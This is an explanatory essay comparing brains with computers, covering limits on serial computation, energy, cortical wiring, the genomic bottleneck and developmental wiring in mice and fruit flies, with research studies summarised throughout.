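The brain can't do a long, exact calculation in which each step needs the previous result. Predicting a planet's path might take a million small time steps. At 10 milliseconds per step, neurons would need almost three hours, while a gigahertz processor that spends 100 cycles on each step would finish in a tenth of a second. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient* notes that errors also accumulate from step to step, so each step has to be very precise. People can work through long proofs, but *Concerning the Neural Code* (2018) describes this as a slow, chaotic process of visiting the steps out of order and gradually arranging them.

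Extra processors don't necessarily help. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems are inherently serial, meaning that no efficient method can split them into parts that run side by side. Its examples include mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making.

Deep search is also impractical for a brain. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* points out that a chess player can explore only one sequence of moves at a time. At one position a second, a player considers 180 positions in three minutes. Each position has about 30 legal moves, so that is too few to cover every possible move and reply. In the same time, a program that examines a million positions a second could cover every line five moves deep, counting each player's moves separately.

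Finally, a slow brain can't easily reuse one circuit for many jobs. Suppose a visual system has to apply the same 100-weight filter at a million places in an image. A processor that does a billion operations a second can store the weights once and apply them at one place after another, finishing in a tenth of a second. A brain needs a separate copy of the circuit at each place, or 100 million synapses in all, and has to grow and adjust every copy.

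Making copies has limits too. More than a million cells carry signals out of each eye. One neuron for each possible line between two of these cells would require 5 × 10^11 neurons, about six times as many as the brain has. Feldman and colleagues used counts like this to rule out visual methods that are fast enough but need too many units.

Computers don't always get the full benefit of their clock speed. Fetching a number from main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, so a program in which every step depends on such a fetch can complete only 5 million steps in half a second, not 500 million. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes inherently serial work as close to the worst case for current AI hardware, which is designed to do many independent calculations at once. But 5 million steps is still at least 50,000 times as many as the brain can complete in that time.

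### Is it better to be slow when power is limited?

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that slowness is the right choice for a brain on a fixed energy budget. Suppose a machine has N elements that each store a weight and compute with it, as synapses do. If each element works f times a second and uses energy E each time, the machine's power is

P = N × f × E.

If P and E stay fixed, a system that runs a thousand times faster can have only a thousandth as many elements. The table starts from Cannell's figures of 10 watts, a top rate of 1,000 steps a second, and 2 × 10^14 synapses that store 5 bits each.

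| Steps per second | Power to run all the synapses | Synapses that 10 watts can run | Bits they store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10 watts | 2 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| 10^6 | 10 kilowatts | 2 × 10^11 | 10^12 |
| 10^9 | 10 megawatts | 2 × 10^8 | 10^9 |

Cannell estimates that a brain running at megahertz rates would give off about as much heat per unit of surface as a graphics chip, and that at gigahertz rates it would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. He assumes a surface area of only 0.01 square metres, whereas a sphere with the brain's volume has about 0.06. Even with the larger area, the surface would have to be at about 7,400 kelvin to radiate the 10 megawatts produced at gigahertz rates, compared with 5,800 for the Sun.

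All three designs on a 10-watt budget perform the same number of operations a second. Cannell prefers the slow one because it can store more. He estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits over a lifetime after compression, which is close to what the synapses can store. A gigahertz brain could hold only a millionth of that. The match is weak evidence, since it depends on a rough guess about how far images can be compressed, and a learner may not need to keep most of what it has seen. But an animal that has to recognise thousands of places, foods and faces clearly needs a large memory, and it has to make few of its decisions within a microsecond.

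The argument assumes that every element both stores and computes at each step. A conventional computer separates storage from computation. Its stored weights use little energy while idle, so a small, fast processor can work through a large memory. Moving the weights is what takes energy. In the earlier example, a chip that reads a brain's worth of weights 100 times a second uses 300 kilowatts to move them. If each step needed only 1% of the weights, the power would fall to 3 kilowatts.

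Cannell illustrates the trade-off with graphics chips. In 2022, one chip could perform enough operations to run a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand chips together could store one such network and run a thousand copies of it at once, using less than a kilowatt per copy. That is far more than the brain's 10 watts, but an engineer can supply it.

Energy also can't fully explain why brains are slow. Cannell calculates that transistors working at the brain's low voltages could still switch at megahertz rates. Transistors were never available to natural selection, so the brain's slowness may be a good use of 10 watts even if selection never eliminated anything faster.

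### Does speed reduce the number of operations?

Running the same method faster doesn't change how many operations it takes. In the filter example, the processor stores one-millionth as many weights as the brain, but both perform 100 million multiplications for each image. A machine that used the brain's methods unchanged would still need the full 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith estimates, however few processors it had.

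Speed reduces the number of operations only if it allows a method that takes more steps in sequence but does less work in total. For example, to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a parallel machine can compare the name with every entry at once. A serial machine can compare it with the middle entry, discard half the list, and repeat. Intermediate methods divide the list into more than two parts at each step.

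| Steps in sequence | Total comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 300 |
| 6 | 60 |
| 20 | 20 |

The first few extra steps save nearly all the work, and a brain has time for them. Even 20 steps at 10 milliseconds each take only a fifth of a second. For a problem like this, a gigahertz processor would need almost as many operations as a brain.

Working in parallel can require even more extra operations when the task is to find the shortest route through a network of 1,000 junctions, each with 10 roads. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that settles one junction at a time, takes up to about 100,000 operations, mostly in sequence. A simple parallel method repeatedly combines the best known routes between all pairs of junctions. It needs only about 110 steps in sequence but about 10^10 operations, 100,000 times as many as Dijkstra's algorithm. Neurons might avoid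 these extra operations by sending a wave of spikes along every road at once, with delays that match the roads' lengths, and detecting which spike arrives first. That would take few operations, but in half a second the wave could complete only routes with fewer than about 100 junctions.

Cannell argues that the brain uses close to the smallest possible number of sequential steps for vision, and he treats this as evidence that its circuits are efficient. But a circuit with very few steps may need more operations than a deeper one, as the list and route examples show. Selection for quick reactions could therefore have made the brain less efficient by this measure. Engineers have built networks that exceed the brain's limit on sequential steps. ResNet-152, the image classifier mentioned earlier, passes each picture through 152 layers in sequence, which would take neurons about a second and a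 half at 10 milliseconds a layer.

A fast machine can play chess with far fewer operations than a brain. Desktop programs have beaten grandmasters for about two decades. At 10^10 operations a second, such a program performs about 2 × 10^12 operations in three minutes, while a player's brain performs 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^17 synaptic operations. If only 5% of those go to the game, the brain still uses 50 to 5,000 times as many as the program. Some of that gap comes from the program's exact arithmetic and reliable memory, and chess has precise rules and is not a game brains evolved to play. Nobody has shown a comparable saving from serial methods in recognising objects or controlling a body, which occupy much more of the brain.

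## How does the volume of wiring limit the brain?

Because spikes travel slowly, a brain can respond faster if its neurons sit close together. But axons and dendrites fill most of the space between neurons, so every added connection pushes the neurons further apart. *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits* (Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens, 2002) reports that a cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 100,000 neurons, a billion synapses and 4 kilometres of axon.

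### Why large brains are sparsely connected

Imagine a brain in which each neuron connects to a fixed share of all the others. If the number of neurons doubles, each neuron needs twice as many connections, so the brain needs four times as many synapses. The connections also have to reach further. If every connection had its own wire of thickness d, then N neurons that each connect to a share f of the others would need fN² wires, each roughly as long as the brain's width, L. A brain made only of wire would have a volume of

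L³ ≈ fN² × L × d².

L is then proportional to N, and the volume to N³, so doubling the neurons makes the brain eight times as large. Real axons save wire by branching, and one axon can form thousands of synapses. Even with branching, doubling the neurons would quadruple the space needed for the synapses alone.

If each of the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex connected to every other, they would need 2.6 × 10^20 synapses. At a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, the cortex would occupy about 260 cubic metres, the volume of a small house.

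Ringo (1991), in *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size*, used a model to argue that each neuron must connect to a smaller share of the others as brains grow. Otherwise, much of the added size would go to maintaining connections, and the longer axons would slow the brain down. Neuron counts in real brains fit this argument. A neuron with 10,000 synapses can connect to at most 1 in 1,000 of the 10 million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but only 1 in 1.6 million in a human's.

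Ringo expected larger brains to be more specialised as a result. When distant neurons can share few connections, neurons that work on the same problem need to be close together, and each region has to rely mostly on local information. Further growth may eventually stop increasing processing power. *Evolution of the human brain* puts the peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a human brain, though this is an extrapolation, since no primate has a brain that large.

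### How much of the cortex should be wire?

Thin axons carry signals slowly, but thick ones take up space and push neurons apart, which makes every axon longer. Chklovskii and colleagues calculated the thickness that gives the shortest delays. They imagined changing the thickness of the wiring in a piece of grey matter while its synapses and other parts stayed the same size.

Let V be the volume of the tissue, φ the share of it that is wire, and d the wire's thickness. Wires have to cross the tissue, so their length grows with its width, V^(1/3). The volume of wire is therefore

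φV ∝ d² × V^(1/3).

Speed in an axon without myelin grows with the square root of its thickness, so the delay is

T ∝ V^(1/3) / √d.

The volume that isn't wire, (1 − φ)V, stays constant. Using this to eliminate V and d gives

T⁴ ∝ 1 / [φ × (1 − φ)^(2/3)].

The delay is shortest when φ is 3/5. The best value for dendrites is the same, because the distance a signal can travel along a dendrite before it fades also grows with the square root of thickness.

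The table shows the effects of other values of φ. In the second and third columns, the synapses stay the same and the delay changes. The last column shows how much room remains for synapses and other non-wire parts if the delay stays the same. All values are relative to those at φ = 60%.

| Share that is wire | Delay | Volume of tissue | Room for synapses at a fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
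| 40% | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 1.14 | 4.00 | 0.46 |

Reducing delay is by itself a weak reason for a brain to be 60% wire. With 40% wire, the tissue would be a third smaller and only 3% slower, which looks like a worthwhile trade-off for an animal that has to carry it. The proportion of wire matters more if the animal needs a certain speed and benefits from having as many synapses as possible, because 40% wire would then leave 18% less room for synapses.

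Chklovskii and colleagues measured the share of volume taken up by wire in electron microscope images of mouse brains, leaving out cell bodies and blood vessels. It was 59% in the visual cortex, 62% in the olfactory cortex and 54% in part of the hippocampus. None of these differs significantly from 60%, although the samples were tiny and came from two mice.

Other data fit less neatly. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* (Karbowski, 2015) averaged published measurements from several mammals and found that axons take up 39% of grey matter and dendrites 34%, or 73% together. Some researchers count the swellings where an axon forms synapses as part of the axon, which may explain some of the difference. In Karbowski's model, which also includes blood vessels and supporting cells, minimising delays gave unrealistic results. Minimising the volume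 of wire matched the data well, as did fitting in as many synapses as possible for their size. The share of wire is therefore evidence that the cortex is near some constrained optimum, but not that evolution was minimising delay. Chklovskii and colleagues acknowledge that selection may have optimised some other property.

If the cortex already holds as many synapses as it can without slowing down, it can't store memories just by adding synapses. It would also have to remove or shrink existing ones to make room.

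### Why grey and white matter are separate

Most of the brain's long axons run apart from the grey matter, in white matter that takes up 44% of the volume of the human cortex. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, explain this separation as a way to keep local signals fast.

They first estimated the delay in a network where any neuron can connect to any other. With wire of the best thickness, synapses take up a fixed share of the volume, so n neurons with n² possible synapses of volume v need a space about (n²v)^(1/3) wide. The typical delay is then about

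t ≈ n^(2/3) × v^(1/6) / β,

where β is about 1 metre per second for an axon 1 micrometre thick. A network of 10,000 neurons, roughly a column of cortex, has a delay on the order of a millisecond. For the whole human cortex it would be several seconds.

The brain avoids such delays by combining dense local networks with sparse long connections. Suppose each of N neurons sends one myelinated axon of thickness D to a distant region. To fit them all, the brain has to be about √N × D wide. Speed in myelinated axons is proportional to thickness, about 5 metres per second for each micrometre. The delay is width divided by speed, so D cancels out and the delay depends only on √N. It is about 20 milliseconds for the human cortex and 0.6 milliseconds for a mouse's. These formulas ignore constant factors, so the results are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

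Long axons that run through a local network push its neurons apart. Thickening the local wires can't make up for the extra distance, because signal speed grows only with the square root of a wire's thickness. Bundling the long axons into separate tracts keeps most of them out of local networks, but neurons beside a tract then need wires that go around it to connect with enough neighbours.

Wen and Chklovskii showed that separating grey and white matter is worthwhile when the combined cross-section of the long axons is much larger than the cross-section of a local network. The combined cross-section is about ND² for N axons of diameter D. With 10^10 axons 1 micrometre thick, the human cortex has a combined cross-section of about 10,000 square millimetres, compared with about 0.25 square millimetres for a local network half a millimetre wide.

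The model also predicts that grey matter is about 1 millimetre thick, close to the few millimetres found in real brains. It predicts that grey matter gets about 40% thicker when brain volume increases tenfold, and the measured increase is about 30%. These predictions support the delay explanation more strongly than the share of wire does, because the model wasn't fitted to cortical thickness.

### How thin can an axon be?

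Thinner axons would save space and energy, but channel noise limits how thin they can be. In a thin enough axon, a single channel that opens at random can change the voltage enough to open neighbouring channels and start a spike that the neuron didn't send.

In 2005, Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin simulated false spikes in axons. The rate rose exponentially as the axons became thinner, according to the news article *Axon size matters*. BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* quotes their finding that false spikes exceeded 0.02 a second in axons 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres thick. That rate is 2% to 20% of the average firing rate that Carlsmith assumes. According to *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability*, false spikes limit reliable signalling to axons at least 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres thick.

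Castelvecchi's conclusion in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that axons are already nearly as thin as they can be is true of the thinnest ones, but the typical cortical axon is 0.3 micrometres thick, about three times the limit set by noise. Chklovskii and colleagues' equations imply that reducing all wire to a third of its thickness would shrink the tissue by 55% but lengthen delays by a third. The need for speed could therefore keep most axons thicker than the noise limit.

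### Do brains use as little wire as possible?

To test whether neurons are placed where they need the least wire, Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006) used the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* to calculate the best positions for 279 neurons. Most neurons were close to their calculated positions, but some were far away. The researchers suggested that the way axons find their targets during development, and the special role of some neurons in controlling movement, might explain the exceptions.

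Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) found much more room for improvement. By rearranging components without changing which ones were connected, they cut the total wiring length by 48% in the worm and by 32% among 95 areas of macaque cortex. The worm results probably differ partly because Chen's team included the wiring to sense organs and muscles, which ties many neurons to particular places.

Kaiser and Hilgetag also built networks of the same size using only the shortest possible connections. Signals in these networks had to pass through more intermediate components than in the real ones. The long connections in real brains therefore use extra wire but save processing steps, which matters a great deal when each step takes about 10 milliseconds.

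Individual axons show a similar trade-off between length and delay. Budd, Kovács and colleagues (2010), in *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation*, reconstructed 19 axons from cat visual cortex and calculated the shortest tree that could reach the same synapses. The axons of excitatory neurons could have been 14% shorter, and those of one type of inhibitory neuron 24% shorter. But the shortest trees often took roundabout routes to individual synapses. In one example, the path to a synapse was 0.85 millimetres along the real axon and 2.63 millimetres along the shortest tree. At 0.3 metres per second, a signal would take about 3 milliseconds by the first path and 9 by the second.

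Running a separate branch straight to every synapse would minimise delay but take 40 to 50 times as much wire. Real axons use slightly more wire than the minimum and usually keep delays below twice the shortest possible. A later review, *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* (Budd and Kisvárday, 2012), found signs of the same compromise in the fibre tracts between cortical regions, but too little data to test for it in the circuits within a region.

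The resources wiring requires may also depend on more than its length. In the shortest network connecting a set of points, a wire only ever splits in two, and the three branches at each junction lie in one plane and meet at 120 degrees. Meng, Piazza and colleagues (2025) tested these rules on human and fruit-fly neurons, human blood vessels, tropical trees, corals and a small flowering plant in *Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks* (published in *Nature*, January 2026). All six networks broke the rules. In human neurons, 79% of junctions were two-way splits, but others had more branches. The branches often didn't lie in one plane, and their angles varied widely without peaking at 120 degrees.

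Meng and colleagues then treated each branch as a tube with a minimum circumference and looked for the smooth shape with the least surface area. This problem is mathematically equivalent to one in string theory, a branch of physics, and they used methods from that field to help solve it. Very thin tubes follow the shortest-wire rules. As the tubes get thicker, two nearby forks move closer and merge into a single three-way split. A branch much thinner than the one it grows from should leave at a right angle.

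These predictions fitted all six kinds of network better than predictions based on minimal length. Among junctions in human neurons where the two main branches were about equally thick, 18% had a third branch at a right angle. Of the 4,003 such side branches in the human sample, 98% ended at a synapse, so growing straight outwards may let a neuron reach its neighbours using little material.

Surface area also affects energy use, because a spike has to recharge the membrane it passes along. But corals and trees fit the same predictions without sending spikes, so the most likely explanation is the resources needed to build and maintain branches. The results are about the shape of junctions and don't test whether neurons are in the best places or have the best connections.

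### Rewiring a fruit fly's brain

A more direct test is to change a brain's wiring and measure how well the brain works. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) did this in a computer model based on the fruit fly's connectome, a map of its 139,255 neurons and the 54.5 million synapses that connect them.

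The researchers converted each picture into activity in the fly's 8,000 light-sensitive cells. The activity then spread through the network in three steps. In each step, a neuron added up its inputs, weighted by the number of synapses, and passed on a result between -1 and 1. The model based its decision on the average activity of the Kenyon cells, a group of neurons involved in learning. Training could weaken a connection or change its sign, but couldn't make it stronger than its number of synapses allowed or add new ones.

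The researchers compared the real connectome with four rewired networks. They measured wiring by multiplying the distance between two neurons' cell bodies by the number of synapses connecting them.

| Network | How it differs from the real one | Total wiring | Accuracy on shapes and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Each neuron has as many outgoing connections, but to random targets | Much more | Higher |
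| Pruned | The unconstrained network with connections removed | The same | Higher |
| Distance-matched | Synapses move between pairs of neurons that are equally far apart | The same | Slightly lower |
| Reweighted | The same neurons connect, but with different numbers of synapses | About the same | Slightly lower |

All five networks told yellow shapes from blue ones almost perfectly, and the real connectome was right 92% of the time even before its connections were trained. Telling circles from stars was harder, partly because the networks were trained on shapes in the left half of the picture and tested on shapes in the right half. On this task, the real connectome scored 64% and the unconstrained network 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

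In the third task, the networks had to classify pictures by whether they contained more yellow or more blue dots, with both colours covering the same area. The real connectome was right 64% of the time when one colour had 1.5 times as many dots as the other, and 85% when it had 5 times as many. Real flies also find larger ratios easier.

Long connections probably helped because they spread information quickly. In the unconstrained network, nearly every neuron was active by the second step, while activity spread more gradually through the real connectome. Three steps may be too few for activity to reach all the neurons in the real connectome, so the model's three-step limit could explain part of its disadvantage.

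Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the real connectome gets close to the best accuracy possible for the amount of wiring it uses. However, the pruned network was more accurate with the same total wiring. The real connectome was the most accurate only among networks that also had the same mix of short and long connections, which is a narrower result than the study's abstract suggests. The researchers also tested only one example of each rewired network. Distance between cell bodies is a rough measure of wiring, since an insect's cell bodies mostly sit at the edge of its brain, away from the synapses.

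The results may not apply to the rest of the fly's brain either. *Inferring Latent Geometries in Weighted Spatio-Functional Networks* (Cerioli and Cerioli, 2026) estimated how much of each region's wiring follows from distance and how much from a hidden similarity in function. On a scale where 0 means distance alone, the visual regions scored 0.19 and the regions that process smell scored 0.79. Short wiring seems to matter most in the visual regions, which these tasks depend on.

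### What chips escape and what they don't

A chip needs far fewer long wires than a brain because each wire can carry many signals in turn. To report a spike, a machine could send the ID number of the neuron that fired, which takes 34 bits for the cortex's 16 billion neurons. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, the whole cortex would generate about 5 × 10^10 to 5 × 10^11 bits a second. About 50 to 500 wires, each carrying a billion bits a second, could replace the long axons that fill the white matter.

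Signals also travel much faster in a machine than in a brain. Wen and Chklovskii estimate that a signal takes 20 milliseconds to cross the human cortex. In that time, an electrical signal could travel 3,000 kilometres along a wire. A brain therefore has to be compact to be fast, whereas an engineer can spread a machine across a building.

But a chip still uses energy for every millimetre it moves a bit. At the 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre used earlier, sending all those spikes 10 centimetres would take 0.5 to 5 watts. Fetching the weights of all the synapses those spikes affect would take far more, as in the earlier example of a separate memory. Storing the weights beside the circuits that use them avoids this, but then the designer again has to think about where to place each part and how to connect it.

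It is less clear whether a machine without the brain's wiring limits would need fewer operations. Sparse wiring already keeps the number of operations down, because each spike reaches only about 10,000 synapses. But it can also add operations by making signals pass through intermediate neurons, as in Kaiser and Hilgetag's short-wired networks. The pruned fly network had the same total wiring as the real one but longer connections, so it must have had fewer synapses, yet it was more accurate. A machine with long connections wherever they help might therefore need somewhat fewer operations than a brain. We can't tell how many fewer from the fly experiment, because it compared accuracy on three simple tasks instead of the operations needed to reach the same accuracy.

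## How much of a brain can the genome specify?

Every animal grows its brain's wiring from a single fertilised egg, using instructions in its genome, the DNA it inherits from its parents. The human genome is far too small to list all the brain's connections, a limit neuroscientists call the genomic bottleneck.

### A list that doesn't fit

DNA is a chain of base pairs, each one of four kinds, so each stores 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which makes 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. People carry two copies, but these are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

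The simplest list of the brain's wiring would name the target of every synapse. Picking out one of 10^11 neurons takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so 10^14 synapses need

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out the strength of each synapse. Even if every target were among the million nearest neurons, naming each one would take 20 bits, and the list would still be more than 300,000 times too long.

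Published figures for the genome's size differ. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, one of the winners of the contest over Cannell's estimates, gives 400 megabytes for the same 3 billion base pairs, or about one bit per base pair. This factor of two matters much less than the fact that only part of the genome affects the brain. The same DNA has to build the rest of the body, and Erdil notes that humans share a significant portion of it with plants, which have no neurons. Much of the genome also consists of repeated sequences with no known function. If a tenth of the genome affects the brain, the list is 6 million times too long.

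The gap is much smaller for small animals. The table shows the same calculation for a roundworm with about 7,000 synapses and for the fruit fly whose connectome appeared earlier. The fly's genome has about 180 million base pairs.

| | Neurons | Bits in the genome | Bits to list the synapses | List divided by genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 2 × 10^8 | 6 × 10^4 | 0.0003 |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 3.6 × 10^8 | 9.3 × 10^8 | 2.6 |
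| Human | 10^11 | 6 × 10^9 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 600,000 |

The worm's genome could hold its wiring diagram thousands of times over, yet worms with identical genes still differ in their wiring. *Emergence of clustered synapses during the development of a nervous system* found that only about 40% of the clustered synapses in one adult worm also occurred in others. In fruit flies, *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* found that more than half of the connections between neurons, most of them weak, did not reliably recur from brain to brain. The strong, reliable connections made up only 7% to 16% of the total but contained 50% to 70% of the synapses. Many of the bits in a complete list of connections therefore describe chance differences in development, which the genome doesn't need to store. The factor of 600,000 measures how far the genome is from listing every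 connection in one particular brain, and specifying a working brain could take much less information.

### Zador's argument

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador concluded from this shortfall that the genome must contain rules for making connections, since it can't list them all. A short rule can wire a network of any size. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid however many neurons there are. Real rules must be more complex, but the cortex may consist largely of copies of one basic circuit, which the genome would need to describe only once.

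Zador thinks such rules, rather than clever learning, explain most of what animals do. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. By comparison, one artificial network was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to hear as many answers.

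Natural selection should favour inborn skill when it is as good as learned skill, because an animal born with the skill is more likely to survive its first weeks. Learning is worthwhile when conditions vary between lifetimes. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

Zador also suggests that the bottleneck improves the circuits that the genome encodes. A model with too many adjustable numbers can overfit, which means it fits its examples perfectly but fails on new ones. In Zador's example, a straight line through the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 gives 10 as the next number, but a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through all four points and then give 42. A regulariser is anything that steers a learner towards simpler solutions. A small genome might act as one by favouring wiring rules that work in many circumstances.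 Zador points out that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring.

He adds that the human genome could have been much larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size. This is weak evidence that the human genome's small size is an advantage, because a genome 40 times as large would still be about 15,000 times too small to hold the list and so would not have removed the bottleneck.

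The calculation also can't establish how much of an animal's behaviour is inborn. Erdil starts from the same shortfall but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the genome has room only for the brain's architecture, its learning algorithm and some basic instincts, so the brain must learn its weights during life. Part of the disagreement may come from the two having different animals in mind, since people spend far longer learning than spiders do. But it also depends on how much skill a short set of rules can produce before any learning, which researchers can test in artificial networks.

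### Squeezing a network through a small genome

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test by Zador and his colleagues. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger one. Each neuron in the larger network has a binary label, which stands for the molecules that mark a real neuron. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates all of the larger network's weights.

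Training alternates between the two. The researchers train the larger network on its task for a short time, then train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights as well as it can. Its imperfect copy becomes the larger network's new starting point, and the cycle repeats, 500 times in one experiment. The aim is to minimise

J = E₀ + γH,

where E₀ is the larger network's error before it does any learning of its own, H is the size of the genomic network, and γ sets how much size counts. In practice, the researchers chose a size and then made the error as low as they could.

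The table gives the results for sorting images into ten categories, where guessing would score 10%.

| Task | Adjustable numbers in the larger network | Compression | Score before its own training | Score of an uncompressed network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

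When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to chance, so the small network had encoded the weights' arrangement and not just their typical size. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played its first games nearly as well as a fully trained network.

The compressed networks started with a higher score than networks with random weights but learned no faster, improving along the same curve. Zador had expected the bottleneck to help explain how animals learn so rapidly, but this experiment supports only the claim about inborn skill.

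The results for transferring skill to a new task were mixed. A network that started with compressed weights for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from nothing. Compressed weights for photographs were more useful for reading house numbers, and worked as well as the full set of weights despite coming from 92 times fewer numbers. With only the first layer transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed version. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning. Early layers detect features that many kinds of image share, so compression seems to have preserved those general features.

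The best evidence for regularisation comes from a simulated cheetah that had to run forwards. Uncompressed networks often learned to move it in odd ways, such as tumbling or gliding on its back. Networks with compressed starting weights made it run normally, and they adapted faster when Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by half. But these weights were compressed only 4.9-fold.

All these ratios are far below 600,000. The researchers argue that larger networks allow more compression, because labelling N neurons takes only log2 N binary digits each, or 37 for 10^11 neurons. The smallest possible genomic network therefore grows only with log N. A network of that size could distinguish the neurons, but nobody has shown that it could give them useful connections. The method also uses what a network learns in training to adjust its "genome" directly, which natural selection cannot do.

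Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) extended the approach in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They built a network from copies of one module and used a small network to generate the links between them. The tasks required remembering up to 40 recent binary digits. Training thirty links between modules of 80 neurons directly means adjusting 192,000 weights. The size of the generating network stayed almost constant as the tasks got harder. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated links also withstood random changes better than directly trained ones. Some generating networks took much longer to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

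Other researchers have made the step from genome to network more like growth. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact developmental code had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. However, the comparison included only 65 competent random networks, and their weights followed a different distribution. Letting synapses change with activity helped the grown networks adapt, but their inherited layout mattered more. The earlier experiments also left out the need for an animal to keep functioning while its nervous system changes. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) takes up this problem by representing the wiring as a function of the neurons' positions and the animal's age.

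### How a mouse's eye connects to its brain

Real development fills the gap with several processes, which biologists have studied closely in the connection between a mouse's eye and its superior colliculus. This part of the midbrain helps the mouse turn its head and escape from predators. Neighbouring cells in the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, send axons to neighbouring places in the colliculus, so the colliculus contains a map of what the eye sees.

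Chemical gradients lay out a rough version of the map. In *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* (2018), Ito and Feldheim explain how this works along one axis. Retinal cells have a receptor protein called EphA, which is most abundant on the temple side and least abundant on the nose side. Cells in the colliculus have ephrin-A, a protein that mostly repels axons with EphA and increases from front to back. It strongly repels axons from the temple side, so they stop near the front, while axons from the nose side can continue to the back. Other signals order the map along the second axis.

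Researchers have also added extra receptor to some retinal cells. *Connecting the Retina to the Brain* explains that these experiments showed that an axon's position depends on how much receptor it has relative to other axons, not the absolute amount. The same rule can therefore spread axons across the colliculus even if the overall level of receptor varies.

The genome needs very little information to specify gradients. Listing one of a million positions for each of a million cells would take 20 million bits. Two crossed gradients can assign rough positions to all of them using a small set of genes, and an eye with more cells would need no more genes.

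The growing axons then correct their positions by overgrowth and pruning. *Quantitative assessment of computational models for retinotopic map formation* describes this process in mice. By the day after birth, the axons have grown past their targets and run the whole length of the colliculus. They then sprout branches and lose the ones in the wrong places. The map is ordered before the eyes open at 10 to 12 days, although the branches keep shrinking for a few more weeks.

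Spontaneous activity helps determine which branches survive. Waves of spikes sweep across the mouse's retina from before birth, and *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* reports about one wave a minute during the first days after birth. Neighbouring cells fire together in a wave, so the timing of spikes carries information about which axons belong side by side, and the genome doesn't have to specify each cell's neighbours.

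Ito and Feldheim describe mice that lack one of these mechanisms. Without normal ephrin-A signalling, some axons end in the wrong place. With disrupted waves, axons reach roughly the right place but spread too widely, and neurons in the colliculus respond to larger areas of the visual field. Part of the map survives in either case, but the map is badly disordered in mice with both defects.

Experience makes further adjustments, including some that no genome could specify in advance. The corresponding region of a barn owl's brain contains a map of sounds aligned with its map of sights. When researchers fitted young owls with prisms that shifted everything they saw, the owls' map of sounds shifted to match.

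### Matching types of cell

Gradients work well for smooth maps, but many circuits have to connect particular kinds of neuron. Cells can do this by recognising combinations of proteins on each other's surfaces. If each protein is either present or absent, six proteins give 64 combinations, and 37 give more than 10^11.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) changed such a combination in *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code*. A fruit fly has about 50 types of smell-sensing neuron, and each connects to its own type of partner in the brain. One type detects a male scent that discourages males from courting each other. Some of the surface proteins on these neurons attract partners, and others repel the wrong ones. When the researchers altered the levels of five of these proteins, nearly all the axons switched to a partner that promotes courtship, and the males courted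 other males much more often. Changing only four of the proteins gave a less complete switch.

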